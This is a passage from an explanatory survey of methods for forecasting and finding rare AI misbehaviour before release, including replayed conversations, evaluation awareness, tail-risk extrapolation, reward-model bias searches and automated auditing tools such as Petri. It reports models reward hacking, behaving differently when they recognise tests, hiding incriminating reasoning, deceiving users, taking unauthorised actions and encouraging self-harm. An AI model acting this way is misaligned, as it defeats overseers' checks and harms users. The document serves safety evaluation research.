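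Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause of the error was software that differed from the live product's, and report that they have since fixed this. Whether a model misuses the browser seems especially likely to depend on how the browser is connected, although they do not trace the error to that connection.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported no calculator hacking in simulated answers from GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is less reassuring because an earlier simulation almost missed the behaviour in GPT-5.4. OpenAI checked the revised simulation software by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations, and the median error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 1.5. But the earlier forecasts, which included calculator hacking, had the same median error, so this figure does not show that the revised software would detect it.

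OpenAI now also compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both cancel out. If the replays show only an eighth of the cases for both models, OpenAI can still detect that the rate has doubled. The fifth step, checking forecasts after release, has been harder to sustain. After making the GPT-5.5 forecasts, OpenAI changed its software too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. It promised to make such checks possible in future.

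### Tests that models recognise

A model may also be less likely to recognise a test built from real conversations than one built from invented ones. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, matters because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests. It can also grow during training. A speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a run in which it rose from 2 per cent at an early checkpoint to 20.6 per cent at a late one.

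Suppose a model uses an exploit on 5 per cent of the prompts it takes for real use and never on those it takes for tests. If it recognises all of 1,000 handmade prompts as tests, it will show no exploits, and applying the rule of three would give a false upper limit of about 0.3 per cent for the rate in real use. If it takes only 5 per cent of replayed conversations for tests, 1,000 of them would produce about 47 exploits.

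Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They showed separate copies of the model complete records of its behaviour and asked whether each record came from real use or a test. They also searched its reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how others will grade or monitor it.

| Source of the prompts | Classed as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
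|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | almost 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

GPT-5.2 classed 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from all the traditional tests, including mathematics and research questions, as tests. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. This shows that it could recognise the tests when asked, but doesn't show that it was thinking about them while it worked. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test much less often. The rate for scheming was 26.8 per cent, but almost all of those mentions came from one large dataset about sabotaging a safety test. In eight of the 15 scheming datasets, GPT-5.2 never mentioned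 an alignment test.

Models showed slightly less awareness of being tested in the replays than in real use. In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply suggests that this is because tool errors and other surprises make a model suspect a test. The study does not link calculator hacking to this awareness, so the main reason to replay conversations in that case is still the range of prompts they provide.

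### Public conversations for outside testers

OpenAI's conversations are private, so an outside auditor cannot repeat the study. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write a new final answer to about 100,000 of these conversations.

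GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on these prompts about as often as in real use. Users had finished writing the prompts about 18 months before GPT-5.1 was released, so an auditor without access to OpenAI's data could have found the exploit. With 100,000 conversations, that auditor would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of any behaviour that occurs three times per 100,000 answers to these prompts.

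For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the older WildChat conversations predicted actual rates less accurately than recent ChatGPT conversations, with average errors of a factor of 2.44 and 1.75 respectively. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Errors were much larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to tools and long tasks, including calculator hacking, so the good result for GPT-5.1 may not carry over to other models. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent were just a single greeting.

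Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour grew only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for answers that concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because the grader could no longer see what the model had doubted.

Public prompts also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of them to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging invented high-stakes scenarios, and both methods ranked those models in nearly the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this is because behaviour on ordinary prompts reveals something about high-stakes behaviour, because both methods mainly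 measure general quality, or for some other reason. GPT-5.4 Thinking might also score OpenAI's models too favourably, although using another OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the order.

### Replaying work that uses tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model acts on the outside world. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and an untested model with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex.

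An invented response must fit the situation to be convincing, so the researchers gave the simulating model the original record of the task, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated records side by side and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated record 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

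This realism has to be checked again for every model. When GPT-5.6 Sol was both the model under test and the judge, simulated records won 42 per cent of the time. The simulations for GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.5 had shown, including actions that users had not authorised, and OpenAI's internal monitoring found an increase of similar size. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new model was flagged about half as often for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

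### Errors that the grader repeats

An accurate forecast does not prove that the grader is accurate. The same grader is used to count misbehaviour before and after release, so if it misses half the cases both times, the two rates still agree. If it misses an exploit entirely, both the forecast and the measured rate for that exploit will be zero, even if the exploit occurs.

False alarms also matter when the behaviour is this rare. If a grader wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, it produces about 100 false cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, nearly three times the 35 real ones in GPT-5.4. People have to read a sample of the flagged answers to find out how many are genuine. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused the grader to wrongly flag some answers as fabrications.

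To identify deception, the grader often relies on the model's reasoning for evidence of what the model knew or intended. That evidence may be getting weaker, as OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there. Calculator hacking is comparatively easy to detect because the tool record shows the calculation.

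### Failures that past conversations do not contain

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Other researchers estimate the rates of rarer failures from the prompts in a small test that come closest to causing them.

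Collecting more past conversations doesn't help find exploits that depend on something new. Users may ask different things of a more capable model, or connect it to new tools. Before OpenAI introduced the Nerdy personality, for example, no conversation could have contained its system prompt. A developer can insert a new system prompt into old conversations, but they won't show what people will say to the new personality.

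The mix of conversations also shifts between releases. For the typical category, misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations probably make the best prompts. Their method regenerates only one answer per conversation, so it could miss an exploit that builds up over several replies. In early trials, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those trials measured average rates for known behaviours, so they would not have detected a slow exploit that nobody had listed.

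## Forecasting rare failures from the worst prompts in a small test

Even a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such failures from small tests that might not contain any. They measured how close each test prompt came to causing a failure, then extrapolated from the ten worst prompts to the worst prompt in a much larger set. Anthropic, where most of them worked, published a summary under the same title that compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down.

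### What a passed test leaves out

An ordinary test records whether the model's answer to a prompt was acceptable. Because the model's output is partly random, an acceptable answer could come from a prompt that fails one time in ten or one time in a billion. The elicitation probability distinguishes these prompts even if neither fails during the test.

Testers have two ways to measure how likely a prompt is to produce a failure. If failure means writing one particular sentence, they can multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word of that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model and works even for probabilities far below one in a million. If failure can take many forms, they have to sample many answers to the same prompt and count the failures.

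Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three kinds of risk when a model receives n prompts:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50 per cent.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

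The worst-query risk and the aggregate risk can differ widely. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the worst-query risk is 0.001 per cent and no prompt comes near the 50 per cent threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63 per cent.

### A line through the ten worst prompts

Suppose that the top 1 per cent of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1 per cent have at least one in 10,000. A pass-or-fail test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find no failures, but the probabilities show that prompts ten times as rare are 100 times as likely to produce one.

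Simply continuing this trend would give 1 per cent for the top prompt in 10,000, 100 per cent for the top prompt in 100,000, and an impossible 10,000 per cent after that. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each elicitation probability p into an elicitation score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so every score corresponds to a probability below 1. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

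log S(ψ) = aψ + b

To fit the line, the researchers rank the m test prompts by score. The highest score gets a share of about 1/m, the second highest about 2/m, and so on. They fit a and b to the top ten points by least squares. With 1,000 prompts, these points run from about the top 0.1 per cent to the top 1 per cent. The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores.

Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −log n, so

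−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting the score back to a probability gives e^(−e^(−Q(n))). The paper's final formula has a minus sign before b, which contradicts the line above it and appears to be a misprint. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus sign.

In the example, the two known points give a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.52:

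| Prompts (n) | −log p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability of the top prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (known) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% (known) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, n, multiplies −log p by two thirds, so −log p follows a power law in n. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 99.6 per cent instead of 1.7 per cent.

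The same line gives the other two risks. About one prompt in 51,000 would have an elicitation probability above 1 per cent. If the line held for all the prompts, the aggregate risk across 100,000 of them would be about 12 per cent, several times the risk from the worst prompt alone.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of events such as record floods, provides some support for the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which gives a straight line in the tail. They base this assumption on an analogy with how language models improve during training, so the main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

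### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts that tried to extract the answer. Jones and colleagues divided these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared each forecast with the worst prompt in the deployment set. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

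The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The figure was 86 per cent when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. The line's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

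The next table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means off by a factor of ten. The last row comes from a separate experiment on power-seeking and similar behaviour.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk of one harmful sentence | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Behaviour frequency for a harmful keyword | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Aggregate risk of one harmful sentence | 1.29 | 2.52 |
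| Behaviour frequency for misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.67 is large for a method that is usually within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 per cent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a typical factor of at least 2,500. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the average error for worst-query risk from about 2.0 to 1.3 but hardly improved the log-normal method.

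Schwarzer and Niekum explain why the line's forecasts tend to be too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 result, but by chance it may be a one-in-5,000 result. On average, such errors raise the forecasts. They also show that a different rule for assigning the rank shares can remove this bias, but not the random error.

### Power-seeking answers

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that the user had not asked for. They wrote 107 questions, each with two possible answers. The misaligned answer showed power-seeking, resistance to shutdown, or an attempt by the model to copy itself or important data elsewhere. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyse existing policies or create new ones, which counted as power-seeking. They varied the system prompt, using 100,000 versions that gave the model different jobs and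 manners. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer.

The average error in forecasting worst-query risk was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was smaller when no test prompt made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The log-normal method did slightly better when the researchers combined the results of ten questions for each system prompt, with an error of 6 points against 7. The researchers caution that answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

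### Prompts missing from the sample

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest test scores are already in the straight part of the tail. An exploit tied to a rare context can make both assumptions false.

The model described earlier invents references in 89 per cent of its answers to special prompts and 0.04 per cent of its answers to ordinary ones. If only one prompt in 1,000 were special, a test of 500 prompts would contain no special ones 61 per cent of the time. In that case, all 500 would have the same elicitation probability, so the forecast would be 0.04 per cent for a deployment of any size. But a deployment of 90,000 prompts would contain about 90 special ones, and the model would invent references in response to about 80 of them.

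Schwarzer and Niekum give the general formula. If a share ε of prompts belongs to a rare, high-risk kind, the chance that a test of m prompts misses that kind while a deployment of N prompts contains it is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

In an experiment built around this problem, a model had to keep a password secret. The test had 44 prompts and the deployment had 891, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts. By the formula, there is about an 82 per cent chance that the test contains no attacks and the deployment contains at least one.

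Training against a learned reward may make such gaps common, and it produced one in the chatbot that encouraged only vulnerable users. Even a carefully fitted forecast based on conversations with the other 98 per cent of users would have given little warning.

The problem also appears with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat conversations marked as toxic and measured the probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for all of them. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60. For other measures, such as a toxicity score with a fixed maximum, the forecast was too high because the real scores levelled off.

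A developer cannot rule out this error by showing that the test prompts closely resemble real ones on average. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that, in a large enough deployment, the worst prompts from two distributions can differ in score by any chosen amount, even when the KL divergence between the distributions is arbitrarily small.

They propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. But the training required examples of the rare prompts, and they warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may learn to fail in ways the score does not measure.

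### Asking the same question thousands of times

Calculating the probability of one exact sentence takes little compute, but it misses every other way of giving the same harmful information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 answers to each prompt and counting those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when they used the highest probability seen in the test as the forecast. When the deployment set contained a prompt that failed more than half the time and the test set did not, the forecast predicted this in 75 per cent of cases. The errors were smaller than in the main experiment partly because 100 answers cannot measure very small probabilities, which leaves less room for a large relative error.

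Repeated sampling can also reveal rare failures directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests, no more than Qwen2.5-7B did. After 10,000 sampled answers to each request, Llama had complied at least once with 74 per cent of the requests, compared with 63.9 per cent for Qwen.

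The exact wording of a request greatly affected the results. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Llama's estimated probability of complying rose from about one in eight million to 28 per cent under the worst rewrite. An elicitation probability therefore describes only one wording, so a developer who tests a single phrasing of each kind of prompt could miss an exploit that a slightly different phrasing would trigger.

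### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

In the precursor to this work, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a random prompt would make a much smaller model choose a particular next word or word fragment. Their models had one, two or four layers and were small enough to run on more than four billion random prompts to find the true probabilities. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

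One approach was importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution in which the rare output is more common, then gives each result less weight to correct for this. The other approach fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated from it. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. But importance sampling has to find at least one prompt that produces the output, so Wu and Hilton were still interested in methods that could work when this search fails.

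Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to answers instead of prompts. They altered a model's internal activity to make it misbehave more often, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model gives it 20 per cent of the time. Each occurrence then counts as 0.0005 of a failure. If the bad answer appears about 100 times in 500 samples, the weighted total is about 0.05 failures per 500 answers, or one in 10,000.

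The method matched estimates from plain sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, though the tests used only 20 leading questions for each. It needs access to the model's weights and a judge that can recognise the bad answers. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst prompt in an unseen set, but that set was only about twice as large as the test set, and both contained rewrites of the same requests. That is much easier than forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000.

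The best estimator depends on whether overestimates or underestimates matter more. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduced a new method for the same task and small models as Wu and Hilton. It generally beat the best earlier method when both kinds of error counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. That bias may be useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

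Methods that need only a model's answers can be used on commercial products. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, to estimate how often answers become extremely long, they find the longest tenth, generate more prompts like those that produced them, find the longest tenth of the new answers, and so on. Three such steps reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. They tested ten open models, plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 answers. However, their prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical rule, and they stress that the results do not estimate how often real users would see the behaviour. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) develops related methods for estimating the probability of rare answers and studying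 what those answers have in common.

### What a forecast of an exploit would need

Jones and colleagues tested misuse and misaligned choices, not reward hacking. To forecast an exploit, a developer would first have to define it precisely enough to score. This is easy for a fixed pattern, such as the lone "{" that fooled judges of mathematical answers, because the developer can compute its probability directly from the model. Flattery or a false claim of having searched the web can be worded in many ways, so the developer would need many answers to each prompt and a grader other than the reward used in training.

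The grader's false alarms would hide any trend below the false-alarm rate, because every prompt would appear to fail at least about that often.

Selecting the ten highest scores also favours prompts that scored high by chance. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a true elicitation probability of 1 per cent, and the developer samples 100 answers to each. By chance, about 18 prompts would show the exploit four or more times, so the top ten would all appear to have rates of at least 4 per cent. A line fitted to them would predict even worse prompts that do not exist. Sampling new answers to the apparent top prompts would correct their scores. Jones and colleagues also suggest saving money by stopping sampling early for prompts that are unlikely to be among the worst.

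The prompts would have to come from the setting where the model will be used, for example from replayed conversations. The developer would also have to measure the trained model, because the starting model's behavior is a poor predictor of how it will behave after training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs in which models could exploit loopholes in coding tasks. The rewards came from programs, not learned judges. A model that cheated more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its answers were cheating. Changing the order of the tasks or the learning rate could also shift that point considerably.

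## Automated search for reward errors and for the prompts that expose them

To forecast an exploit, a developer must already know what it looks like and have prompts that come close to eliciting it. Automated search can help find both. A developer can search the learned reward for kinds of answers it scores too highly, even before training a policy on that reward, or search a trained policy for prompts that elicit bad answers. In both cases, a language model proposes ideas, tests them and refines the ones that work.

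### Searching a reward model for biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that ranked first at the time on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They looked for features of answers that the reward model prefers and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does not. To isolate a feature, they had another language model rewrite an answer to include it while changing as little else as possible. The strength of the reward model's preference is then

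average of r(x, answer with the feature) − r(x, answer without it)

A feature counts as a bias if this average is above zero and the judge prefers the answer with the feature less than half the time.

The search ran separately on 20 topics, such as Python debugging or opinions on politics, with prompts that a language model had written:

1. Six open models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
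2. A language model reads the scored answers and suggests features that might explain the scores. The researchers do not mention reward models, so that it does not just repeat biases it has read about.
3. The rewriter, the reward model and the judge test 64 of these suggestions.
4. The 16 most promising survive, and a language model writes four variations on each. The testing and selection then repeat, for five rounds in all.
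5. The finalists face new prompts, rewriters from three different companies and a strict statistical threshold. The researchers then remove duplicates and features that people would not mind.

This left 17 candidate biases in seven of the 20 topics. In a final test on unused prompts, ten of these biases were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

### Triple spaces and invented details

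The strangest result was that, on political questions, Skywork-V2-8B preferred answers with three spaces between words. The search got there in four steps:

| Candidate feature | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

One sampled answer contained a typing error, which led the search to try other typographical faults. None of the sampled answers used triple spaces, so nobody could have found the triple-space bias just by reading the high-scoring ones. Five rounds of refinement found more than testing 320 suggestions in a single round, though the researchers ran each version only once.

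A more worrying bias appeared in answers to questions about plausible events that never happened. The search suggested that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with short, unsourced quotations from named officials. Wang and colleagues suspected the bias was broader, so they tested answers with specific but false details about the event. The reward model scored these 2.52 points higher on average, while the judge preferred them only 16 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.52-point lead corresponds to a predicted 93 per cent chance that people would prefer the answer with the invented details.

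### Biases that depend on the prompt

Some preferences appeared only on certain prompts. The researchers tested seven formatting features on 512 varied prompts, and the reward model favoured only bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. Lists may suit how-to guides, so this preference may not be an error, but a developer who checked only the varied prompts would have missed it. The preference for triple spaces extended to most, but not all, topics where users wanted conversational text.

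To see what the search might miss, the researchers planted three biases in a reward model, toward section headings, lists and openings such as "Sure". The language model that suggests features could identify the bias toward these openings even when random noise largely hid its effect on the scores. It did best when a feature was present in many sampled answers and absent from many others. These results are rough because each condition had only ten trials, and they cover only the initial suggestions, not the later rounds.

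The search also misses any bias that its judge, Claude, shares with the reward model, because it discards that bias as a legitimate preference. Calls to the judge were the main expense, which is why Wang and colleagues studied only one family of reward models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a later method that used just 50 scored pairs of answers to find six suspected biases in another reward model, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious language. Further training on examples of these biases improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks.

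### Known biases in current reward models

Researchers can also test for biases they already suspect. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models, four of them recent and one older:

| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured long answers, and several newer ones penalised them |
| Hedging | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure" |
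| Position | Preferences shifted by 2–28% with the position of an answer in a list |
| Agreement | The models preferred the user's wrong answer 24–63% of the time, on questions they otherwise got right |
| Style | Scores correlated with how typical an answer was of particular language models, by up to 0.4 in either direction |

The length result suggests that fixing one reward error can introduce another. The developers of the newer models had chosen training data to remove the well-known bias toward long answers. Some of these models then scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one more often than they should. A developer who tested only for the bias toward long answers would have missed this error.

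*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues) studied how length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness affect preference models' choices. When the researchers exaggerated one of these features in an answer, the models chose that version more than 60 per cent of the time, and their choices differed from human preferences in about 40 per cent of cases. In the training data, the features had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) but a clear positive one with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36). Training on corrected examples reduced the rate of mismatch with human preferences only from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

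The automated search missed a bias that Fein and colleagues measured in the same Skywork model, one of the five they tested. The model preferred the user's wrong answer 31 per cent of the time. The search reported no bias on users with a mistaken belief, although this was one of its 20 topics. A likely reason is that it avoided features that require major changes to an answer, and agreeing with a false belief often requires such changes.

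### Training a model to find bad prompts

A search of the policy starts from a description of bad behaviour and looks for prompts that elicit it. An investigator model is a language model that writes such prompts for another model, the target. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained investigators with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded successful prompts. Their investigators got the target to invent facts 85 per cent of the time.

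Reinforcement learning works poorly when the behaviour is very rare. Suppose one prompt elicits it once in a billion answers and another once in a million. The second is a thousand times better, but 1,000 sampled answers to each will almost certainly contain no example, so both prompts get zero reward and the investigator has no signal to learn from.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tackled this problem in 2025 with what it calls a propensity bound. As Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains, the method draws answers from a separate proposal model and uses them to calculate a lower bound, which gives the investigator a smoother reward. The simplest bound of this kind assumes that the proposal model q writes only answers that show the behaviour. If p is the target, then for a prompt x

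log P(behaviour) ≥ average of [log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)]

where the average is over answers y from the proposal model. For example, suppose there are only two possible bad answers, and the target gives them with probabilities of one and four in a million. The true chance of the behaviour is five in a million. If the proposal model writes each answer half the time, the bound is four in a million. If it writes them in the target's own proportions, 20 and 80 per cent, the bound is exactly five. The investigator can therefore see that a prompt has improved long before the target gives a single bad answer. The calculation needs the probabilities that the target assigns to each answer, which an outsider can compute for an open model but usually not for a commercial one.

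According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab, the investigators searched open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and found previously unknown problems, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Schwettmann describes a case in which a Qwen model told a simulated user with depression to cut themselves.

Transluce later applied automated search on a larger scale in *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, with over 175,000 example conversations. Some are harmless, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash replying in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma. Others are dangerous, such as a Qwen model advising a seriously ill user to end their life to spare their family the expense. The researchers do not know what caused these behaviours,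 which may be unrelated to a learned reward.

The searches also exploited errors in their judge. An early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the search found prompts that elicited this advice. A search that optimises prompts against an LLM judge can hack its reward just as a policy can. To reduce this problem, people reviewed the conversations the search found, and a language model revised the judge's instructions until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'.

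### Searching for kinds of prompts

A search that optimises individual prompts may produce ones that no user would ever write. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for categories of prompts. A category is a short description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." One language model proposes categories, another writes varied prompts for each, and a reward model scores how badly the target model's answers break a chosen principle.

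They tried two ways to improve the categories. One uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes them. The other keeps a pool of the prompts that drew the worst answers, has a strong language model describe what those prompts have in common, and then tests new prompts that fit only part of the description to help identify which part leads to bad answers.

Across 12 principles and seven target models, both methods beat the simpler searches used for comparison. GPT-4.1-Mini recommended illegal weapons when users asked for a list of essential prison survival items. Claude Sonnet 4 produced sexist stereotypes when asked for funny names for women's courses. Llama 3.1 8B predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a timeline of technology over the coming centuries. None of these requests looks like an attack, and a fixed test set could easily omit them all.

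### Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that uses a general-purpose model, without special training, as the investigator, or auditor. A researcher writes a seed instruction that briefly describes a scenario and what to test. For example, it might test whether the target model endorses a bad idea when the user claims to be an expert. The auditor then plays the user, invents any tools the target needs and talks to it over many turns. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model scores the conversation on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user.

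In a pilot study, Anthropic tested 14 models using 111 seed instructions and five auditors, which produced 555 conversations per model. Five judges scored each conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. Some models tried to report a company for dumping water into the ocean even though the water was clean according to the company's documents.

Petri mainly saves researchers' time. Anthropic had spent more than an afternoon building an evaluation of how much models rely on their written reasoning, and recreated it with Petri in about 15 minutes. But people still had to supply the ideas, because the models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios.

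The auditor's conversations also looked artificial. It used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats, which could help a target recognise the test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes more realistic seed instructions and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the target sees them. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47 per cent. The release also added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181.

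With greater realism, several targets unexpectedly took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the conversations and found a likely reason: the opportunities to misbehave came later and were surrounded by mundane material, so some targets missed them. A target can therefore score better because it didn't notice an opportunity to misbehave.

In May 2026, Anthropic released Petri 3.0 and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. An add-on called Dish runs the target with the real product's system prompt and surrounding software, which matters for exploits that depend on a particular setting, like the goblins in ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. The new version also connects to Bloom, a tool that generates many tests of one chosen behaviour. Anthropic had used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including sycophancy towards deluded users, and designing and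 generating the tests took only a few days.

### What a successful or failed search proves

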